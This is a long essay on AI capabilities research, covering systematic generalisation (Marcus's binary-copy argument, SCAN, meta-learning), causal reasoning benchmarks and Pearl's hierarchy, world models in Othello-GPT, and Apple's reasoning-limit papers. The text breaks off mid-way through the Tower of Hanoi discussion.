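Lovely published his essay on 1 December 2026 but had written most of it about a year earlier, before the results in mathematics. By his count, the press had reported AI hitting a wall at least three times: in March 2022 with the Nautilus essay, in late 2024, and after GPT-5. Yet Lovely writes that the curve stayed steady and steep on "basically any measure" of capabilities. His example is a chart from the evaluation organisation METR that measures the tasks models can complete by how long they would take a skilled person.

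His explanation is that each technique follows an S-curve, in which gains come slowly, then quickly, and then level off as researchers exhaust the idea. But researchers are always testing new ideas, and if one takes off as another levels off, overall progress continues. Moore's law held for decades in this way, as chipmakers moved to a new wavelength of light when they could print no finer circuits with the old one. Lovely sees the same pattern in late 2024, when reports of diminishing returns from bigger models roughly coincided with the first reasoning models. The reports could therefore be right about one technique but still mislead readers about the field as a whole.

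This is a good answer to the slowdown claim, and it has become stronger in the year since Lovely wrote it. But like Browning and LeCun's argument from history, it relies on track record, and Lovely accepts that the process can't go on forever.

His essay, if anything, suggests that scaling alone is not enough. If progress depends on a succession of new methods, then adding data and chips to the methods of 2020 was not enough, and Marcus was right in *Fortune* that the field would need "genuinely new ideas". But he expected those ideas to come from companies "willing to think outside the box", and doubted that reasoning models could rescue the existing approach. The large AI companies have since gone much further with reasoning models than he expected, at least in mathematics and programming.

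## Can neural networks generalise beyond their training data?

Marcus's doubts about each new model go back to a technical argument he published in 1998 about systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a learned rule correctly to combinations, lengths or values that were absent from training. People do this easily when the rule is simple. Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time could not, because of the equations used to train them.

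### Copying even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained networks to copy binary numbers. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), gives a four-digit version that is small enough to follow by hand. These are the training examples:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
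| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Marcus trained a neural network on four binary numbers, each paired with an identical output. All four ended in 0, so they were even. When he tested the network on 1111, which is odd, it usually answered 1110, whereas the people he asked said 1111.

The network has four input units, one for each digit, a few hidden units in the middle, and four output units. Back-propagation changes each weight leading into an output unit by this amount:

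change in weight = r × (t − o) × o(1 − o) × a

Here r is the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of each step, t is the target, o is the unit's output, and a is the activity of the unit at the other end of the connection. Suppose r is 0.1, the fourth output unit gives 0.5 early in training, and a hidden unit that feeds it has an activity of 0.8. The target is 0, so the weight changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8, or −0.01. The fourth unit's target is 0 in every example, so t − o is always negative and every training step lowers every weight leading into that unit. The unit ends up giving nearly 0 whatever the input.

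The other three output units learn to copy their digits, but this does not help the fourth. The equation for its weights contains its own target and output, and no other unit's. All four receive signals from the same hidden units, but each has to learn its own weights for those signals. There is a similar problem on the input side, where the fourth unit is always 0 in training. This makes a 0 for all its connections, so their weights keep their random starting values, and a 1 that appears there after training is multiplied by those random weights.

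A rule with a variable, such as f(x) = x, would not fail in this way, because binding x to 1111 gives 1111. A computer's copy instruction does the same thing to every digit, so it works even if the last digit has never been a 1 before.

Marcus also ran the experiment with ten digits. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers copied them correctly, but one trained only on the even numbers turned 1111111111 into 1111111110. He varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples, and the result stayed the same. Experience with a related task did not help either. He trained a network to copy every number and then taught it to reverse the digits using only even numbers, but it failed to reverse the odd ones.

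Marcus does not call the network's answer a mistake, since the last digit was never a 1 in training and 1110 fits the evidence as well as 1111. He objects that people draw a different inference, and do so very early in life. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of "sentences" such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*, then sentences made of new syllables. The infants attended longer to *wo fe fe*, which broke the pattern, than to *wo fe wo*, which kept it.

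Marcus himself points out that the argument applies only when a network spreads one variable over several units and trains their weights separately. If a single input unit holds the whole number, with an activity of 7 for seven and 12 for twelve, then one connection with a weight of 1 copies any number. Such a network generalises because it can represent few other functions, so it could never learn arbitrary pairings such as the names and numbers in a telephone directory. Marcus concluded that psychologists needed other designs or other learning methods, and that the successful ones might implement rules rather than replace them.

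The argument applies only partly to modern networks. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so what it learns about a digit in one place can carry over to another. But each token in its vocabulary also has some weights of its own, and a token that never occurs in training poses the same problem as the fourth digit.

### Jumping twice

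By 2017 neural networks dominated machine translation, where most sentences are new to the network. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wanted to know whether the networks handled new sentences by learning rules. They wrote SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a left turn. They tested 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time, and varied which commands they held back from training.

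| Commands held back from training | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions (training went up to 22) | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, one network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, so it was not simply looking up answers. But it was combining pieces it had seen in many similar settings. On the longer commands, giving the best network the number of actions to produce raised its score to only 60.2%.

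The gap between "turn left" and "jump" shows most clearly what went wrong. The training data contained both commands only on their own. But LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network was often trained to produce it. JUMP occurred only as the answer to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal representations of the commands. "Run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 is the maximum, whereas the closest match for "jump" scored 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as the same kind of command as "run" and "look", so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

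A few more examples helped, but less than they would help someone who had understood the rule. After training on eight different combinations with "jump", the network got 38.3% of the rest right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. Oddly, one network that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation, and described the earlier evidence as inconclusive. Some of that evidence favoured networks. In 1998, Rodriguez and Wiles had found that simple recurrent networks could develop a counting strategy to recognise a simple language of palindromes. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports substantially better results on the new verb from a network that handles syntax and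 semantics separately. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), though their errors suggested that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. These results show that the failure was not common to all neural networks, but they do less to answer Marcus, who had already been asking for more built-in structure.

### Training on many small languages

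Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got much further without adding any symbolic components. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and changed its training exercises. Each exercise used a tiny invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for functions, such as "repeat the previous circle three times". The words' meanings changed from one exercise to the next. The network received some study examples and a new instruction as a single string, and had to produce the right row of circles.

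Across 100,000 such exercises, only a method for working out meanings from the study examples and combining them always helps; memorising the meaning of a word is useless. Lake and Baroni call this training meta-learning for compositionality. After it, they froze the network's weights and tested it, alongside 25 people, on a language the network had not seen.

The people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks scored 82.4% when it drew its answers at random according to their probabilities, and 100% when it always gave the most probable one. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included typical human errors in the training, at about the human rate, which makes the near-match with people less impressive. The results on SCAN don't have this problem, because they involved no human data. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 99.27% on new combinations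 with "jump", and the new method reduced it to 0.22%.

This refutes the claim that a standard network can't learn to use a new word systematically after a single example. But the method failed on every longer sequence in SCAN, and on all three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, another benchmark. Lake and Baroni write that meta-learning will not by itself let a standard network handle exercises unlike those it practised on. Their network also cannot produce a symbol outside its fixed vocabulary, which is close to the problem Marcus described in 1998.

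In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) later set a harder test for a network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They gave it 100 new instructions within the same small grammar, each with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 instructions right for every pairing, 24 right for only some pairings, and 25 wrong for all of them. On one instruction its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, though no rule in the language depends on the colour.

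The network had practised functions that repeat something between two and eight times. It could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any functions whose output had length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised shorter and longer outputs. This is their most damaging result, because four is well inside the range of the training data. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that such networks succeed, if at all, only when one defines the task very narrowly.

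Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new instructions, and people had made errors on about a fifth of the old ones. They strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same ways, which is hard to doubt when the task is to repeat something four times. They also argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, which no test score can provide. They may be reading the 1988 paper correctly, but on that reading its challenge is much less relevant to what a machine can do.

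### What counts as beyond the data?

In the Nautilus essay, Marcus described deep learning systems as "outstanding at interpolating between specific examples they have seen before" but prone to errors on unfamiliar cases. A few months earlier, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) had criticised this kind of description in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They use interpolation in its geometric sense, in which each training example is a point and a new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of those points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

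In high dimensions almost nothing lies inside. If points come at random from a ball in d dimensions, a known theorem says that a new point will probably fall within the hull only when the number of examples exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d

With 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. Balestriero and his co-authors found the same pattern in standard image collections and in the representations inside a trained image network, which describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they picked 30 of those numbers at random, 99% of ImageNet test images were outside the hull. So image classifiers nearly always extrapolate in this sense, and they often do it well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that this happens even when test and training cases come from the same distribution.

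Marcus's binary numbers are a good test of whether this answers the critics. Each string of digits is a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as the string has digits, and no corner of a cube lies within the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues also use the corners of a cube as an example. The numbers 1100 and 1111 are both missing from the four training examples in the table above, so both lie outside the hull of those examples. But Marcus's kind of network can learn to copy new even numbers such as 1100, while it fails on odd ones such as 1111, so the convex hull does not separate its successes from its failures.

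Marcus's own definition does separate them. In 1998 he wrote that a case lies within the *training space* if each of its features took the same value somewhere in training. The number 1100 qualifies because each of its digits has appeared in that position before, but 1111 does not. He also pointed out that a case can lie within the training space without being a linear combination of the training examples, so the 2021 theorem does not refute his argument. It does count against his looser language, such as his remark in the same paper that generalising within the training space is, informally, interpolation, because a network that recognises new photographs is doing more than averaging old ones.

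The theorem also leaves the critics with a problem, because applying Marcus's definition requires knowing what the features are, and he says that this depends on how the network represents its input. The features are obvious when the input is four binary digits, but nobody has a list of them for a large language model. Without one, a critic can call every failure out of distribution and every success in distribution. Experiments like SCAN avoid this problem because the researchers decide what to leave out of the training data before they train the network.

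### Which rules do transformers extend?

Most recent experiments of this kind use transformers, and they often test whether a network trained on short inputs can handle longer ones. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three network sizes and nine ways of encoding each item's position in the sequence. They counted a task as solved if a single trained network scored at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect at every input size.

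The networks solved 6 of 16 tasks. For example, they learned to judge whether most digits in a string are 1s and to look something up by its content. They failed to chain two or three such look-ups together or to add binary numbers. They also failed at parity (telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even), where they could not even fit the training examples. This suggests that the training procedure failed to find a solution, whether or not one exists.

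The results roughly follow a pattern. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a conjecture that a transformer can extend a task to longer inputs if there is a sufficiently simple program for it in RASP, a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do. A theory based on a version of RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes correctly, more than any other. It wrongly predicted failure on the single look-up because it leaves out a transformer's ability to choose where to look based on content. Whether a network generalises to longer inputs therefore seems to depend on how well the rule suits the network's design, which gives reason to doubt that one kind of network can learn every rule.

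Generalisation also depends on the training task. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) describes transformers that learned how actions change the state of small artificial worlds. In some worlds one action always undid another, so a network that had learned this rule could infer the results of moves it had never seen. Networks trained only on single actions did not learn to do this. Networks that also had to predict the result of two actions in a row, without seeing the state in between, got at least 93% of the unseen moves right. In other worlds, repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the starting state. The networks never learned to use that rule, even when trained on sequences of eight actions.

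A neural network can keep getting better at unseen examples even after it gets every training example right. In the worlds with actions that undo each other, the network had learned all the moves in its training data after 1,200 steps, but it needed about 16,000 steps to get half of the unseen moves right. An experimenter who stopped training at 1,200 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

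Reinforcement learning helps models generalise to some extent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports on language models trained this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The training puzzles had three or four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers, and the models solved about 40% of those with six. These figures are generous, because a puzzle counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. The models also solved puzzles whose whole pattern of operations had been removed from training, such as dividing one number by another and adding a third.

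SCAN's longer commands are still difficult for models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that models did better when rewarded for correct results than when trained to imitate correct answers, but all the methods got worse as the sequences grew beyond about 26 actions.

A network can extend a task to longer inputs without having learned the rule. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tested this with looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. One task was to apply a formula again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. One type of network could continue for longer than in training when the divisor was 11 or any of the composite numbers tested, but not when it was 19 or 29. Networks that succeeded had not necessarily computed the intermediate results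 that the intended procedure requires. They often generalised more reliably on tasks where they could discard some of the information and still get the right answer.

A network that correctly answers a problem longer than those it was trained on may have learned a rule, or it may be using a shortcut that happens to work. Telling the two apart requires examining the network's internal states. This complicates the dispute between Marcus, on one side, and Browning and LeCun, on the other, over whether networks can learn to manipulate symbols.

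### From small networks to large ones

The critics were right that a small network trained from scratch can fit its training examples perfectly, and do well on randomly chosen test examples, without learning the rule that produced them. But Marcus's proof covered particular designs, and later experiments show that a network can succeed on a task where others failed if it has a different design or a different set of training exercises. The experiments do not show that any design or training method works for rules in general.

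It is hard to say how much of this applies to large language models. Marcus's argument depends on a gap in the training data, such as a digit that is never 1. Training data drawn from a large share of the internet includes every digit in every position, and most words in many settings, so it has far fewer gaps of this simple kind. That makes the model more useful whether or not it has learned any rules. It also makes the argument harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

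Ordinary text may also work a little like Lake and Baroni's exercises, since writers constantly introduce new names and terms and then use them. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that once a network had learned from many tasks to infer rules from examples in its input, it could apply those rules to new combinations. Large language models also learn from examples in their input, but practice on ordinary text had not given GPT-4 the full skill in 2023. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that it scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this figure is weak evidence about current models.

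More recently, Altabaa and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to five large language models, with three solved examples each. They switched reasoning off, so the models had to answer without writing out any steps. At a size of 128, no model solved more than the easiest few, and all five together solved only 2 of 17 tasks. None could reliably tell whether most digits in a string were 1s, which the small transformers had learned to do. But at least one large model could tell whether a graph contained a given connection, where the small ones had failed. Results from small networks are therefore a poor guide to what large ones can do.

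With reasoning switched off, this tests what a transformer can do in a single pass. Given enough intermediate steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. Reasoning models write out such steps, and many models can also run programs, which copy odd numbers as easily as even ones. The proofs of autumn 2026 went beyond the training data in any ordinary sense, and they came from models that could work at length. The network may well still be limited in what it can do in one pass, but that no longer determines what the whole system can do.

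## Can neural networks learn what causes what?

Judea Pearl argues that observation alone cannot reveal the effects of an intervention. His objection would hold even if the training data had no gaps. Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, so some critics concluded that these models cannot learn about causes at all.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl set out three levels of causal question in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association is about predicting one observation from another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about what happens if someone acts, and a counterfactual is about what would have happened if they had acted differently. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates intervention with the question of whether taking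 an aspirin will cure a headache. The matching counterfactual is whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of y when you observe that x is true. It can differ greatly from intervention, written P(y | do(x)), which is the probability of y when someone makes x true.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use the example of chocolate. Countries that eat more of it per head also have more Nobel laureates per head. Here is a simplified version with 24 imaginary countries, using the probabilities from their example:

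| | Many laureates | Few laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Much chocolate | 3 | 3 |
| Little chocolate | 3 | 15 |

Half of the chocolate-loving countries have many laureates, compared with a sixth of the others. One explanation is that chocolate helps people win prizes, which raises a country's chance of having many laureates from one in six to one in two.

Another explanation is wealth. Suppose 12 of the countries are rich, and each of them has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. The 12 poor countries eat little chocolate and have few laureates. We then expect three rich countries in each cell of the table, plus the 12 poor ones in the bottom right, which gives exactly the same table.

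Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would show which explanation is right. About 12 countries would have many laureates if eating chocolate leads to prizes, but the number would stay at six if wealth explains the pattern. Observing a million more countries without changing what they eat would not help, because both explanations predict the same proportions in that data.

Experiments don't settle every counterfactual either. Suppose an experiment confirmed that chocolate raises a country's chance of success from one in six to one in two. If chocolate never does harm, the probability that a successful chocolate-eating country would have succeeded without it is one in three. But if chocolate helps some countries and harms others, that probability could be as low as zero, and the experiment would still show the same rise from one in six to one in two.

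### What the theorem leaves open

Elias Bareinboim and co-authors proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. A learner cannot settle questions about interventions from observational data without making causal assumptions. The theorem concerns information, so it applies equally to neural networks of any size, symbolic programs and people, and it gives no reason to prefer Marcus's hybrids.

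*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes how researchers get past the barrier by making assumptions that limit which causal models they consider. They may justify these assumptions with expert knowledge, or by arguing that they have ruled out only a negligible share of the possible models. In the example above, it is enough to know that eating chocolate does not cause people to win Nobel prizes.

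Pearl called large neural networks "castles in the air". Zečević and his co-authors wanted to find out whether he was right. They note that the theorem seems to disprove the scaling hypothesis, since adding data and parameters leaves a model at the level of association. But they also point out that the training data can contain the causal assumptions, which leaves a loophole.

Their example is altitude and temperature. A scientist can collect measurements from many places and infer that higher altitude makes the air colder. A language model can learn the same conclusion from Wikipedia. The model learns associations between words, but some of those words report what happened when people intervened. The text of a published drug trial, for example, contains the result of an experiment. So the theorem does not show that a language model must lack causal knowledge.

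Zečević and colleagues still deny that such a model is causal. They conjecture that its correct answers to causal questions come only from facts in its training data, which would make it a "causal parrot". They did not prove this, and considered two of the three steps of a proof infeasible or extremely difficult.

Their own tests give it mixed support. They gave models chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of 20 such questions right, worse than the 75% it would have scored by always answering yes. GPT-4 got all of them right, though it may have seen an earlier version of the paper in training. It also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. No encyclopedia contains causal facts about those, so GPT-4 was at least applying a pattern of inference to new names. When asked to recover the known causal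 structure of real and synthetic data sets from the variables' names, GPT-4 did no better overall than the older models.

Emre Kıcıman and co-authors drew more optimistic conclusions in the same year. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their tests covered causal discovery, counterfactuals and the causes of events. Language models did well on the Tübingen pairs, a set of 108 pairs of variables where the task is to identify which variable causes the other. But the models received only the names of the variables, not the measurements, so the test measured what they had already learned. Zečević and co-authors also complain that some pairs are odd, such as the time of a weekly measurement and the protein in a cow's milk.

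*Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) judged that models could answer from existing knowledge, like a combination of experts, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily. Most people also know that smoking causes cancer only because they read or heard it, so relying on recall is not a defect in itself, but it doesn't help when nobody has done the experiment.

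### Tests that knowledge cannot pass

Two benchmarks from 2023 are meant to separate reasoning from recall. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, Corr2Cause, which uses letters in place of real variables. A causal claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal structure that fits the stated correlations and independences. Suppose A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C once you know B. Then A may cause B and B cause C, or the reverse, or B may cause both, so it does not follow that A causes B. But if A and C are independent when B is unknown, and each correlates with B, then both must cause B. These inferences assume no hidden variables and no causal effects that happen to cancel out. The benchmark has more than 200,000 such problems, with up to six variables.

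Jin and colleagues scored models by F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the valid claims and accepts few invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 29.1, not far above the 20.4 for random guessing. Training on the task raised one smaller model's score to 94.7, but the score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they replaced the letters A, B, C with Z, Y, X. Models had shown the same weakness in tests of systematic generalisation.

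Reasoning models did much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports scores of 66.3 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 64.6 for DeepSeek-R1, both of which are now old models. Splitting the problem into four prompts raised o3-mini's score to 83.8, with 95.3% of its answers correct. In both cases the prompts explained a standard algorithm for the task. The scores therefore show that the models could follow a causal procedure, but are weaker evidence about whether they would have thought of it themselves.

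CLadder, the other benchmark, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each question states the causal structure and some probabilities, then asks for a yes-or-no answer. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the benchmark's software. GPT-4 got 71.0% of them right, and GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, got 94.7%.

Clarke and his co-authors don't think this result refutes the parrot argument. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on superficial features such as the length of the question and which of two probabilities was larger. It scored 87%. When they deleted the causal structure and background from the questions, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without numbers needed for the calculation, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke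 and his co-authors think the models probably learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

Their experiments show that a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they are less convincing about what the models do instead. For questions on collider bias, the right answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". The random forest got all of these right, while GPT-5.5 without reasoning got 57%. A model that had learned the benchmark's patterns should have done well on these questions.

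The same models scored about 50%, no better than chance, on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals. That result may depend on the set-up, because Clarke and his co-authors asked the commercial models for one-word answers. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* that OLMo 3.1, a much smaller open model, scored 68.3% on CounterBench, compared with 50.4% in Clarke's paper. They also found problems, including missing information, in 8 of the 50 CLadder questions they checked by hand.

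Dai and colleagues built a harder test with 18 types of question, most of which need an exact calculation. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, scored 46.1%. Training the even smaller Qwen3-8B on about 67,000 examples raised its score from 25.1% to 53.0%. Its average on seven other causal benchmarks also rose, from 59.6% to 68.7%, so at least part of the skill carried over. Before this training, Qwen3-8B answered 35.4% of questions correctly in mathematical notation but only 19.8% when the same kinds of problem were written as ordinary stories. Networks can evidently learn causal calculation, though small ones learn it unevenly.

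A related mistake is to treat a question about intervention as one about association. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that more capable models make this mistake less often.

### Agents that analyse data and run experiments

A good causal reasoner should also recognize when the data are not enough to answer a question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this by giving an agent a story, a table of data and programming tools. In one story, the permeability of farmers' soil affects both their decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion, but nobody has measured it. Permeability has the same role here as wealth in the chocolate example. Some questions can't be answered from the story and the data, and on these the agent gets credit only if it declines to answer.

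On tasks with a right or wrong answer, including whether to decline to answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.1%, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. There were only about 34 such tasks, though each model attempted them three times. GPT-6 Astra had no clear lead on numerical estimates. Still, a model that usually identifies when observation is not enough has learned to apply the theorem in practice.

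Agents can also intervene, which the observer in the theorem cannot do. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a simulated system whose variables had random names, so that recall would not help. Each agent had a limited budget for observations and experiments, and had to name the direct causes of an outcome. If A affects the outcome only through B, changing A will change the outcome even though A is not a direct cause, so the agent has to control for B by holding it fixed while it varies A.

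GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in all 15 cases of a fixed set. Most models ran few or no controlled experiments, and Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of all errors to how the models collected evidence and the rest to how they interpreted it. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from controlled experiments, it named the right causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 when the data were uncontrolled. A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because the agent could test more variables, still without controls.

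Three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted began to do so after reading a five-step procedure, and then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the cases. These models could reason about causes reasonably well but did not plan the experiments they needed. The simulation's linear equations and lack of hidden causes also made the task easier. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that, in a similar environment, even strong agents had difficulty when they could only intervene and not observe, and that agents often stopped too early.

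GPT-6 Astra's result matters more to Pearl's argument than the average does, because it refutes the claim that a system built on a language model cannot discover causes it has not read about. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the agent got its answers by experimenting.

### Looking for a world inside the network

A right answer does not show how a model got it. In Liu's experiments, one of the weakest models properly settled at most 5% of the possible causes, yet named exactly the right set in a third of cases. Some researchers have therefore looked inside networks for a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Theory gives a reason to expect one in some systems. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that predicting well under a wide range of interventions is linked to having a causal model.

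The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model has 25 million parameters and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

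The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information, so they also altered the internal activity to match a different board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts. Probing the network and intervening on it correspond to what Pearl calls seeing and doing.

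The network's encoding of the board seemed complicated at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it is simple if one labels each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Researchers could then change the network's predictions by adding and subtracting vectors.

Othello-GPT refutes the view that training on prediction can only produce surface statistics. But it doesn't involve the difficulty that worries Pearl, because the list of moves completely determines the board, leaving no hidden factor like wealth or soil. The training data also affected what the network learned. A version trained on championship games had a very different internal representation from one trained on artificially generated games.

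Other networks predict well without a coherent model of their world. For instance, the transformers trained on small artificial worlds mastered their training moves long before they could use the fact that some actions undo others.

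## Do the papers on reasoning limits show what the headlines said?

Critics who argue publicly that language models cannot reason mostly cite tests of commercial models on school arithmetic and simple puzzles. A model may fail such a test because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but uses it unreliably, or because the test is flawed. Headline writers usually assumed that the ability was missing.

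### School problems with new numbers

Apple researchers wrote the two papers that attracted the most attention. The earlier one, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), used GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. The researchers turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions. Each new question needed the same steps as the original. They tried the tests on 25 models.

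Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new ones. One possible reason is that the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the drop from the original questions to the new ones was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found the variation in scores between tests striking. For one small model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart. They argue that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change. But chance alone can produce a spread like this. A careless pupil with an 80% chance of getting each question right would average 80 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 4, and the best and worst of 50 such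 tests would typically be about 18 points apart. Chance does not explain, however, why the average scores fell when the numbers in the questions changed.

The best-known result comes from adding an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores dropped for every model tested, including the reasoning model o1-preview. Pupils might make this mistake too, since nearly every number in a school problem matters. It is harder to excuse in the models, which often made it even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark.

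The abstract reports drops of up to 65% "across all state-of-the-art models", but the 65% drop was for Phi-3-mini, one of the smaller models in the study. The abstract also offers the hypothesis that language models cannot reason logically and only replicate steps from their training data. The kiwi problem is better evidence that models are unreliable than that they cannot reason, because o1-mini's only mistake was to include a step it should have left out. Later evidence also counts against the hypothesis. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). A model that can do that is not just repeating old solutions, though it may still make mistakes on simple problems like the kiwi one.

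### Four puzzles and a collapse

The other Apple paper came out in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, so they used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping.
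- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, stacks of blocks have to be rearranged into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the Claude and DeepSeek models, and a program checked every move.

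On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both scored almost zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size where their scores collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made hardly any difference.

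The Tower of Hanoi caused most of the argument, because its solutions get long very quickly. To move n discs, one has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

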